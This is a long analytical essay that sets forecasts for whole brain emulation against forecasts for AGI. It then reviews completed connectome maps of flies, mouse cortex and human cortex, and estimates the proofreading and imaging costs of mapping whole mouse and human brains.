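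A cruder emulation might require less understanding of the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that copying only the brain's electrical structure, with no learning, could be fairly easy and still be useful. The makers of such a copy might never have to work out the brain's learning algorithms. It would be one of the weaker things that people might call emulation, but of these, it probably has the best chance of arriving before brain-inspired AI.

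Byrnes himself thinks the race could be close in one situation, which is that researchers finish mapping a human brain before anyone understands it well enough to build brain-like AGI. The map would then be waiting on a hard drive when the understanding arrived. Even so, he lists reasons why emulation might take years longer:

- The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from how neurons run them, so someone would have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses.
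- Engineers might understand most of the algorithms and fill in the rest with artificial parts. This would be enough for AGI but not for emulation.
- The scan might lack something essential, such as information that neurons store in their gene activity.
- An adult brain has learned to control a real body and might adapt badly to a different one.

Byrnes thinks that, with good secrecy and luck, emulations might precede AGI by a few years at most. Otherwise, the knowledge behind them would spread, and someone would use it to build AGI. He has no obvious reason to want this conclusion. He says he would like to believe that uploading is possible without understanding the brain, because an upload that nobody knew how to modify would be safer.

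Byrnes's argument also applies if language models stop improving for lack of new ideas, which looked like the most promising case for emulation. He already assumes something like this, since he doesn't expect language models to reach AGI. But the neuroscience that would bring emulation closer is also one of the most likely places for AI researchers to find the ideas they lack, so a long stall would give emulation less of an advantage than it first appears to.

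### Forecasts for emulation

Schons has given the most detailed schedule. In 2026 he wrote that a well-tested emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's or a young fish's, could exist within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He called these dates optimistic and said the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could mean the 2090s. He also expects the first emulations to be generic brains, not uploads of particular people.

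His date for a small brain is close to one Koene gave Muehlhauser in 2014. Koene guessed that a first draft of a fly emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, which meant 2029 to 2031 at the earliest. The forecast depended on recordings improving over the next five years as quickly as brain mapping had over the previous five.

The largest survey on the subject gives much later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, questioned 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The median answers were:

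| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey defined an emulation strictly, as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. This sounds more like an upload than the generic brain that Schons has in mind, which probably explains some of the difference between the survey's dates and Schons's. Respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

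Only 12 percent of the memory researchers and 7 percent of the conference group replied, and about a quarter of those who began did not finish. The invitations described the survey only as a study of the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people took part because they already cared about emulation. Only about one in ten respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 percent chance of ever happening. None of the survey's six parts was about AI, so some respondents may have assumed that neuroscience would continue much as it does now.

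Metaculus forecasters fall between Schons and the neuroscientists, with a median of November 2073. Some people think emulation could come much sooner. *Exploring Whole Brain Emulation (2024)*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, put the chance of success within a decade at perhaps more than 10 percent. Its author had heard that a new company was aiming for emulation within five years. He or she was considering investing in it, but noted that five years was suspiciously close to how soon venture capitalists usually want a return.

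A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the first connectome of an adult fly's whole brain expected AGI to arrive well before emulation. Commenting on Byrnes's 2023 essay, the engineer called the prospect of a mouse connectome within about ten years somewhat optimistic.

### Forecasts for AI

In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass a long test in which judges try to tell it from a human, answer expert-level questions, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. About 1,800 forecasters expected an easier version, called weakly general AI, in August 2028. Neither milestone is the same as superhuman AI, because a system could meet the tests and still do worse than the best people at most jobs. However, assembling the model car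 takes a physical skill that superhuman AI wouldn't need.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses a standard closer to superhuman AI. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It surveyed its expert panel in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

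These dates make AI look slower than most people in the industry expect. The institute has itself said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Set beside the emulation forecasts, they look like this:

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
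| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | 2026 | Convincing generic human emulation | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Human brain emulated in full | Median November 2073 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | August–October 2024 | Human emulation that behaves just like the original | Median 2125 |

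### Why the two dates depend on each other

The lower end of Metaculus's range for human emulation is January 2042, more than nine years after the site's median for the first general AI system. Emulation could still come first if AI arrives later than expected and emulation arrives early.

Suppose that the range covers the middle half of the forecast, as is usual on the site. There is then a 25 percent chance of emulation before January 2042. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance of AI taking longer than that. If the two dates were independent, the chance of having emulation but not AI by January 2042 would be

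0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05,

or 5 percent. The chance of emulation coming first at any time would be higher still. Yet forecasters on the same site put it at 1 percent.

Different people answered the questions, and they may not have checked their answers against each other. But the numbers also make sense if, in most futures with early emulation, AI arrived first and did much of the work. This would help explain why Metaculus gives emulation a much better chance in the next two decades than the neuroscientists do. The median neuroscientist surveyed was only 10 percent confident of a human emulation by 2075. Sandberg's model, which also leaves out help from AI, gave emulation hardly any chance before 2040.

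The dates would tend to move together even if AI never helped develop emulation. Cheaper computing brings both closer, and a war that cut off the supply of chips would delay both. If Byrnes is right, any neuroscience that brought emulation forward would bring brain-inspired AI forward too. A few things could push the dates apart, such as AI companies hiring away engineers that emulation projects need, or governments restricting AI but not neuroscience. In general, though, combining an early date for emulation from one forecast with a late date for AI from another doesn't make a likely scenario.

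### Where slow AI meets fast emulation

The overlap looks largest between the timelines of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Schons. The experts give AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. That implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, so AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050. Human emulation would then come first on Schons's timeline, which puts it in the late 2040s.

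This combination is more coherent than one using Metaculus's early dates. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process of emulation, so his schedule doesn't obviously depend on advanced AI arriving first. But the late 2040s is his optimistic date. It also requires success with a small brain, and he considers a delay of 20 to 50 years possible. The neuroscientists' median answer implies less than a 10 percent chance of emulation before 2050, although they had a stricter kind of emulation in mind.

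Faster emulation forecasts can also overlap with ordinary AI forecasts. If emulation has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2034, as *Exploring Whole Brain Emulation* suggests, it could come before general AI if AI arrived only a couple of years after Metaculus's median date. But the post's author doubted that emulation would do much to make AI safer, because this would probably require both faster progress on emulation and slower progress on AI as it neared human level.

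Even if Schons turned out to be right, the emulation that arrived before superhuman AI would be of a generic brain, not a particular person's. His schedule can be tested by the mid-2030s. If no one has a convincing emulation of a fly or a young fish by then, a human emulation in the late 2040s will look much less likely, even if superhuman AI is still decades away.

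## Brains mapped so far

Emulating a fly by the mid-2030s will require a complete wiring map of a fly's brain. Neuroscientists have already published three, the first in October 2024 and the other two in 2026. No one has fully mapped any vertebrate's brain. The best-known mouse and human maps each cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, and people have checked only a small part of the software's work on them.

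### How FlyWire mapped a fly's brain

FlyWire, a project based at Princeton with hundreds of contributors, produced the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reported 139,255 neurons in the brain of one female fruit fly and 54.5 million synapses between them.

After fixing a brain with chemicals, technicians stain it with heavy metals, because cells are almost invisible to an electron microscope without them. The metals stick to the membrane around each cell and make it show up as a dark outline. Next, the technicians set the tissue in resin to make it hard enough to cut.

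An earlier team had cut the FlyWire brain into 7,050 sections, each 40 nanometres thick, and imaged them all. Stacked up, the sections would be less than a third of a millimetre high, but the images take up about 106 terabytes, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome*. The team made the images public, and FlyWire used them to map the brain.

Dorkenwald and colleagues realigned the images and used software to trace the neurons through the stack. Such software makes split errors, which leave a piece of a branch cut off from its neuron, and merge errors, which join two neurons into one.

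Separate software found about 130 million synapses by pairing each place where a neuron releases chemicals with the places where other neurons receive them. Another program predicted which of six chemicals each neuron releases, which gives modellers a first guess at whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. The prediction assumes that each neuron releases only one of the six, but some fly neurons are known to release more than one.

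People then corrected the tracing. Fly laboratories around the world first fixed the tracing of the neurons they wanted to study, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge later worked through most of the rest with help from volunteers. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that proofreading took about 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a little under half an hour per neuron. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, the images date from 2018 and the synapse detector from 2021, so the finished map came six years after the images.

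### What the FlyWire map leaves out

Dorkenwald and colleagues put 826 neurons from the central brain through another round of proofreading to see how many mistakes remained. The original versions scored 99.2 percent against the new ones on a measure that counts both missing and wrongly attached pieces. The shapes of the neurons are therefore close to final, at least in that region.

The map of synapses is much less complete. The team attached 94 percent of the sending sides to a proofread neuron, but only 45 percent of the receiving sides. Most receiving sides are on thin twigs, and proofreaders did not reattach all of these. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but the map has only 54.5 million because the rest lack a proofread neuron on at least one side.

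Missing synapses do limited damage to the map because fly neurons often connect through many synapses. A connection of twenty synapses will still appear if half of them are missing. In their analysis, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted only connections with at least five synapses, which removed many false connections and left 2.7 million. Strong connections largely agreed with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain.

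That may be enough to trace a circuit, but building an emulation also requires knowing how strong each connection is, and the number of synapses is one of the few clues to strength that a map provides. If the missing synapses were spread evenly, a modeller could scale up the counts, but proofreaders attached a larger share of synapses in some brain regions than in others.

The map also omits electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons, because the images are too coarse to identify them. About 13 percent of the cell bodies are not neurons, and the team proofread only a few of the glia. Nobody recorded this fly's neurons while it was alive, so modellers have to use recordings from other flies.

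Using other flies is reasonable for most of the brain, since the wiring is so similar from one fly to the next. The mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells, is an exception because its main neurons vary a lot between individuals. A generic fly emulation might work with a typical mushroom body, but a team trying to preserve what one fly had learned would probably need to map that fly's own.

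### Why the nerve cord matters

FlyWire's map stops at the neck. The motor neurons that control a fly's legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. About 1,300 neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 carry signals back. Researchers already had maps of the cord, but from other flies. To follow a signal from the eye to a leg, they had to match cut fibres in one fly with cut fibres in another, and they had done this for only a minority of the neurons that cross the neck.

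Two teams have since each mapped the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. Bates, Phelps and colleagues published a map of a female's in June 2026, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. The map contains 155,916 neurons, some only roughly proofread, and 155 people spent a total of 38.6 person-years correcting it.

A map of a male fly's central nervous system followed in the journal Cell on 3 September (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, 2026). A preprint of the work, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reports 166,691 neurons and 44 person-years of proofreading. The researchers used a different imaging method from FlyWire's, in which an ion beam shaves the surface of the tissue between pictures. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and resolved 8 nanometres in every direction, whereas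 FlyWire's sections were 40 nanometres thick.

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) called the male map the largest brain map to date. It has the most neurons of any finished map, although the mouse sample described below is about ten times larger by volume. Bates and colleagues say that their map and the male one lack the lamina (the outermost part of the fly's visual system) and the small cluster of neurons behind the fly's simple eyes. FlyWire's map includes both.

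Because the map joins the brain and nerve cord, Bates and colleagues could estimate how strongly each neuron influences every other. They found that most of the influence on motor neurons comes from sense organs in the same part of the body, so a leg's motor neurons respond mostly to sensors in that leg. Longer pathways through the neck coordinate these local loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation seem to supervise them without being essential for movement. The team predicted this from the wiring and did not measure it in a moving fly.

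If the prediction is right, an emulation of the brain alone would leave out much of what makes a fly walk. Its makers would have to invent a substitute for the nerve cord, and if the emulated fly stumbled, they would not know whether the fault was in the brain or the substitute.

Researchers can also compare the several maps to see how far one fly can stand in for another. Berg and colleagues matched about 96 percent of the neurons in the male's brain to a cell type in the female maps, which is encouraging for attempts to build a generic emulation from many animals.

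Proofreading has not obviously become faster, since each of the three maps took around half an hour of human work per neuron. But these projects ran for years and began with older software, so they are a poor guide to what the newest tracing tools can do.

### The larval zebrafish

Neuroscientists hope that the first vertebrate brain to be completely mapped will be a larval zebrafish's. It has roughly 100,000 neurons, fewer than an adult fly's, but a young zebrafish is nearly transparent, so researchers can film almost all of its neurons before mapping the same brain. The Harvard, Google and Janelia project is trying to do this, which no one has done for a fly.

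By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, teams had imaged the whole brains of several larval zebrafish finely enough to see synapses. Software had finished tracing the neurons, and people were correcting its mistakes. A year later, Live Science reported that the near-term goals of the scientists behind the male fly map included mapping the brains of the larval zebrafish and the adult Danionella, another small fish.

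### A cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick said neuroscientists could not hope to obtain the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain along with the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS, a project with more than 150 researchers and funding mainly from the US government, set out to get both from one mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the result.

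The team first recorded the mouse's brain activity while it was alive, at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. Its excitatory neurons, which encourage other neurons to fire, carried a protein that glows when calcium rushes into a neuron as it fires. The mouse ran on a treadmill with its head held still and watched ten-second video clips, while a microscope filmed the glow and a camera tracked its left eye. The clips included motocross, luge, and scenes from *The Matrix* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025).

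The team made 14 recordings over about a week, showing the mouse about 84 minutes of video in each, including computer-generated moving patterns. In every session they repeated the same six clips ten times to check whether the neurons responded consistently. Erratic responses could mean that the recording was poor or that the mouse wasn't paying attention.

Each recording captured about 8,000 neurons on average, at a few depths in the cortex, and together the recordings cover an estimated 75,909. They leave out the inhibitory neurons, which had no glowing protein. Calcium rises and falls much more slowly than a spike, so the recordings show roughly when a neuron was active but can blur spikes that occurred close together.

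Baylor then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where technicians removed the same piece of cortex and cut it into 27,972 sections. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it, because losing several sections in a row could make thin branches impossible to follow across the gap. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to produce 2 petabytes of images, which a group at Princeton aligned and traced.

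To combine the recordings with the map, the team had to find the same cells in both. They used blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks, and experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. One automatic method matched 37,364, about half of the neurons recorded, and agreed with the experts 83 percent of the time. By comparing what the matched neurons do with how they connect, the researchers found that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, even across different layers and visual areas.

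The software detected about 524 million synapses. The total is sometimes given as 523 million, the sum of 186 million in one part of the block and 337 million in the other. The team processed the two parts separately because it had to change the knife partway through. Tests suggest that 96 percent of the detected synapses are real and that the software missed about 11 percent of the real ones.

Cell counts differ much more. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025) gives both 120,000 reconstructed brain cells and more than 200,000 cells. Bae and colleagues counted cells only in the larger part of the block, which has about 65 percent of the sections. They found 144,120 cell nuclei there and identified 84,035 of them as neurons. If the rest of the block is similar, the whole has about 220,000 cells, including about 130,000 neurons. NIH's higher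 figure therefore almost certainly includes glia and blood vessel cells, while the lower one is probably an estimate of the neurons alone.

By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons. That was less than 2 percent of the neurons in the larger part, and some of the axons were still incomplete. For one study, the team traced every branch of 85 excitatory neurons as far as it went within that part of the block.

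Most of the proofreading effort goes into axons. The software traces dendrites well, and 99 percent of the inputs it assigned to a neuron were correct. But axons are thin and can be very long. One excitatory axon ran for almost 19 millimetres, winding through a block little more than a millimetre wide. Correcting an axon took between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At that rate, one axon takes from a day to two weeks, compared with half an hour for a whole neuron in a fly.

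The wiring diagram is still incomplete, although Princeton University said that the exact diagram Crick had thought impossible was now complete. The same article added that proofreading was still going on. No one has checked where most of the axons go, and many begin or end outside the block. In an example from Bae and colleagues, a quarter of one fully proofread neuron's 1,412 output synapses led to loose fragments that the software had not attached to any cell.

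A mouse's brain takes up roughly 500 cubic millimetres, and the sample is about 0.2 percent of that volume. Princeton estimates that the sample contains about 0.1 percent of the whole connectome.

### A fragment of human cortex

The human sample, H01, came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons removed a piece of healthy-looking cortex to reach the damaged tissue beneath it, and the hospital gave the piece to researchers at Harvard and Google instead of throwing it away. Fresh tissue like this is hard to get because surgeons rarely have a reason to cut out normal brain. The sample looked normal under a light microscope, but Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that the woman's epilepsy or its treatment had slightly changed it (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*).

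The team fixed the sample quickly, stained it and cut it into 5,019 sections about 34 nanometres thick. The sample was a slab about 3 millimetres deep, enough to include every layer of the cortex, but only 0.17 millimetres thick. The team could therefore follow many neurons from one layer to another, but branches running sideways soon left the sample. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (2024) counts about 16,000 neurons, 32,000 glia and 8,000 blood vessel cells in the sample. The software found about 150 million synapses.

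Shapson-Coe and colleagues proofread 104 of the neurons, or about 0.7 percent. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) had given the same number three years earlier. The team had produced two versions of the automatic tracing and chose the one with fewer merge errors. Each neuron in it needed an average of 761 corrections, compared with 638 in the other version, which had fewer splits. The team said that no single laboratory could proofread the whole sample by hand, and it opened an online platform where anyone can apply to help.

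A model built directly from the software's output would also have too little inhibition, because the software missed 11 percent of excitatory synapses and 35 percent of inhibitory ones. The team could correct the totals for this, but that doesn't show which neurons the missing synapses connect.

The sample has a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres, and a human brain takes up about 1.2 million. Its share of the brain is therefore

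1.05 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 0.0000009,

or about 0.00009 percent. A complete map would need more than a million samples of this size.

### From worms to people

Researchers have mapped whole brains only in insects and simpler animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 300 to 400 neurons, depending on its sex, a fruit fly larva has about 3,000, and an adult fly's brain has about 140,000. Bates and colleagues also mention complete maps of sea squirts and comb jellies, whose nervous systems are closer in size to the worm's. In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain.

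The mouse fragment has about as many neurons as a fly's brain. The team imaged it in only six months, but they have not been able to proofread the axons nearly as fast. For Schons to be right about a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, the volume mapped would probably have to grow about 500-fold in little more than a decade, and proofreading would have to catch up.

| Organism | Neurons in the map | Share of brain mapped | Proofreading | Date |
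|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, both sexes | 302 (hermaphrodite), 385 (male) | All | Complete | 2019 |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | All | Complete | 2023 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain (FlyWire) | 139,255 | All | All neurons, but under half of synapses attached at both ends | October 2024 |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain and cord | 155,916 | Nearly all | Some neurons only roughly | June 2026 |
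| Adult male fruit fly, brain and cord | 166,691 | Nearly all | All neurons, but 40% of synapses attached at both ends | September 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | All imaged and traced | Under way | Unfinished |
| Mouse, visual cortex (MICrONS) | About 130,000 | About 0.2% | Axons of 1,433 neurons | April 2025 |
| Human, temporal cortex (H01) | About 16,000 | About 0.00009% | 104 neurons | May 2024 |

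## What it would take to map a whole mouse brain and a human one

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain with the technology of the time. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the software's tracing of neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could last 17 years. Schons says figures like these made brain emulation seem absurd to him. He changed his mind because he thinks three new methods could reduce the requirements for a mouse map to about $100 million and five years.

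### Why proofreading costs more than microscopes

Tracing software has to be right almost every time. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each image covers 20 nanometres of depth. Software that loses the axon once in 10,000 images would still leave about five breaks in the trace, and someone has to find and repair each one.

In a dataset like MICrONS, they report, a person needs about 40 hours to correct the nearby part of one pyramidal neuron's axon. (Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex.) A mouse has about 70 million neurons. If every one of them took as long, the work would come to

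70,000,000 × 40 = 2.8 billion hours,

or 1.4 million person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Even at $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, it would cost $28 billion.

Wellcome's *scaling connectomics* puts the labour much lower, at about 100,000 person-years, or less than three hours per neuron. Pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace and many others are smaller and simpler, so 40 hours is probably too high as an average. But the 40-hour figure covers only the part of the axon near the cell, and in a whole brain proofreaders would also have to follow the long axons to their ends.

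Labour is most of the cost on either figure. Andrew Payne founded E11 Bio, a non-profit trying to make brain mapping cheaper. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) says proofreading is more than 95 percent of the cost. But his breakdown of Wellcome's estimate also includes about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. With that included, proofreading's share is between 86 and 95 percent.

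Huang, Katz and colleagues wrote in *Autoproof* that proofreading was still the main obstacle in September 2025. They work at Janelia, where researchers had just finished proofreading the male fly connectome.

### Swelling the tissue

A light microscope normally blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Expansion microscopy overcomes this by enlarging the tissue. In a version called LICONN, technicians chemically preserve a piece of brain, form a gel inside it that binds to its proteins, and loosen the tissue so it can stretch. When they add water, the gel swells and pulls the proteins apart. Repeating the process with another gel brings the total expansion to 16-fold in every direction.

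The technicians then stain nearly all the protein, which makes the cells' outlines visible, much as heavy metals do under an electron microscope. With a standard light microscope, the LICONN team could distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 in depth. It traced the neurons in mouse cortex and hippocampus with software written for electron microscopy and corrected the result by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues say the accuracy was comparable to that of the best electron microscopy.

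LICONN also gives modellers chemical information that electron microscopes mostly miss. The team labelled proteins found only at excitatory or only at inhibitory synapses, so it could tell the two types apart directly. It also trained a neural network to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the general stain alone, which could reduce the rounds of staining needed for a larger sample.

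*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) gives the sample's original volume as 0.00095 cubic millimetres, which took 6.5 hours to image. At that speed, one microscope would need more than nine months to image a cubic millimetre and about 390 years to image a mouse brain.

Faster microscopes exist, but the tissue also has to fit under them. Enlarging a mouse brain 16-fold in each direction increases its volume 4,096-fold, to about two litres. It would have to be cut up to fit, and Collins and colleagues say nobody has a reliable way to do this. The materials that normally hold tissue steady for cutting could stop it from swelling afterwards, and once the gel has swollen, it may be too elastic to cut cleanly. Collins and colleagues suggest using a laser. Gels can also distort as they swell, and software would then have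 to match the severed axons across every cut.

### Giving each neuron its own label

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers use harmless viruses to carry genes for 18 small protein tags into a living mouse's brain. Each neuron that takes up the genes produces a random subset of the tags. After the mouse is dead and its tissue has swollen, technicians wash the tissue with a few glowing antibodies at a time, each of which sticks to a particular tag. The tags in a neuron form its barcode. If the software finds two pieces of axon with the same barcode on either side of a damaged section, it can join them without following the axon through the damage.

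PRISM's 18 tags, each either present or absent, allow 2^18 = 262,144 possible barcodes. Brainbow, a 2007 method, gave about 100 distinguishable colours. Even so, if a mouse's 70 million neurons were spread evenly over PRISM's barcodes, about 270 neurons would share each one.

Shared barcodes do little harm when the neurons are far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a human brain labeled with 25 tags, which allow about 34 million barcodes. Thousands of neurons would share each barcode, but only about 10 million of the 80 billion neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would share one with a neuron they connect to. The neurons' position and shape would distinguish them in many of those cases.

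Getting the tags into every neuron is harder. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the better viruses that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. The tags may also spread unevenly within a neuron, so the far end of an axon can seem to have a different barcode from the cell body.

E11 Bio has tested PRISM in part of a mouse's hippocampus. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that the barcodes made tracing the labelled neurons more accurate. This is good evidence that the idea works, but we can learn little from it about neurons the viruses miss. In *Barcoding Brains*, a sympathetic account of the project, Balwit says nobody yet knows how much labour the method will save.

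Another drawback of PRISM is that neurons have to make the barcodes while they are alive. Anyone who wanted to be uploaded this way would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying, and the method could not be used on a brain that is already preserved.

### Checking the shapes of neurons

Google Research's PATHFINDER works with ordinary greyscale images, so the animal doesn't need to be modified. It divides the images into fragments of neurons and then proposes many ways of joining the fragments. A separate neural network processes a larger area and scores each proposal by whether the result has the shape of a real neuron. An axon that suddenly doubles back or sprouts a dendrite, for example, is probably two neurons joined by mistake. Google trained the scoring network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked.

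The team tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as earlier software, which the team estimated would let people proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than expected. If the full speedup applied to all of the 100,000 person-years in Wellcome's estimate, about 1,200 would remain. At the speed Schons gives, about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years if a person has to be at work the whole time. For comparison, FlyWire's map of a fly brain took 33 person-years.

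The images in the test were unusually good. They came from an ion-beam method similar to the one used for the male fly, which avoids many of the gaps and folds that cause tracing errors. Zanichelli and colleagues say PATHFINDER has yet to be shown to work on other kinds of images. But Collins and colleagues report similarly encouraging results for another program, RoboEM, which made mistakes about as often as human annotators at an estimated four-hundredth of the cost.

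### Whether a mouse map could cost $100 million

Dividing Wellcome's proofreading bill by 84 leaves between $83 million and $250 million. Imaging with electron microscopes would add $200 million to $300 million, so PATHFINDER alone doesn't bring the total down to $100 million. The project would also need cheaper imaging. Payne expects expansion microscopy to match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, and his team's software to cut the cost of automatic tracing by 10 to 100 times. If he is right about both, and if PATHFINDER works as well on swollen tissue, the total would be

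- $20–30 million for imaging;
- $8–80 million for automatic tracing;
- $83–250 million for proofreading.

That comes to between $111 million and $360 million. Later in the same essay, Schons similarly expects the first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions and those after it tens of millions. Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* gives a lower estimate of about $30 million, which would require barcodes or software to eliminate nearly all the remaining proofreading. No one has yet combined these methods on even one cubic millimetre.

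E11 Bio's schedule is just as ambitious. In December 2024, Payne predicted a mouse map within five years, with the volume imaged and the number of barcodes each growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the volume would grow about 100,000-fold in five years.

The US government's programme is slower. The National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain (roughly 17 cubic millimetres) by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In September 2025, the largest volume of mouse brain reconstructed in full detail was still the cubic millimetre from MICrONS, and Zanichelli and colleagues said current projects were aiming for 10 cubic millimetres. In late 2026, the programme is a little over halfway to its first deadline, with most of the increase in scale still to come. Because its 2033 goal is only the infrastructure,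 a complete mouse map looks more likely in the mid-2030s than in 2029.

### From a mouse to a human

A human brain takes up about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or 2,400 times as much as a mouse's. Imaging time grows in proportion to volume, so a useful unit is the microscope-year, the work one microscope does in a year.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest multi-beam electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years, or 80 microscope-years. Multiplying by 2,400 for a human brain gives about 190,000 microscope-years, which is the figure in the LessWrong memo. This assumes that each machine averages 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, the top of the range they consider realistic. They also quote an estimate that a human scan would need 30,000 electron microscopes for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. Collins and colleagues get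 about 333,000 with a different machine, and its designers' allowance for downtime would raise that to nearly 500,000. The memo's figure is therefore optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

The memo's estimate of about 900,000 microscope-years for expansion microscopy with LICONN's current method follows directly from the 6.5-hour experiment. Its lower estimate of 16,000 is much weaker because it assumes that a microscope could image LICONN's tissue 56 times faster, the speed of ExA-SPIM, which the Allen Institute helped to develop. But Collins and colleagues exclude ExA-SPIM from their comparison because its images would probably be too coarse for tracing neurons, even if the tissue were enlarged 24-fold. They also say it images 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day. That is only about 14 times LICONN's speed, which would raise the lower estimate to about 65,000 microscope-years.

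Collins and colleagues have a better candidate for fast optics. In 2024 a team imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, which processes smells, with a thin sheet of laser light. After imaging each layer, the team dissolved it with ultraviolet light to expose the next, so nobody had to cut the gel. The team had enlarged the tissue only twofold, which was too little to show some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues calculate how long the same microscope would take if the tissue were enlarged 4.5-fold. The main estimates are:

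| Method | What has been shown | Mouse, microscope-years | Human, microscope-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes used for MICrONS | 1 mm³ imaged and traced | 1,500 | 3.6 million |
| Fastest multi-beam electron microscopes | Speed of the machine | 80 | 190,000 |
| Fastest transmission electron microscopes | Projected speed | 140 | 333,000 |
| LICONN | 0.001 mm³ imaged and traced | 390 | 900,000 |
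| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed | Never combined, and too coarse at present | 7 | 16,000 |
| Light sheet with dissolving gel, 4.5-fold expansion | Only at 2-fold expansion | 4.7 | 11,400 |

If the last method works, about 1,100 microscopes could image a human brain in ten years. They would cost around $340 million, at the $300,000 each that Collins and colleagues assume. Enough transmission electron microscopes to do it in the same time would cost about $17 billion. Collins and colleagues also estimate that 200 automated cutters would need more than 11 years to slice a human brain thinly enough.

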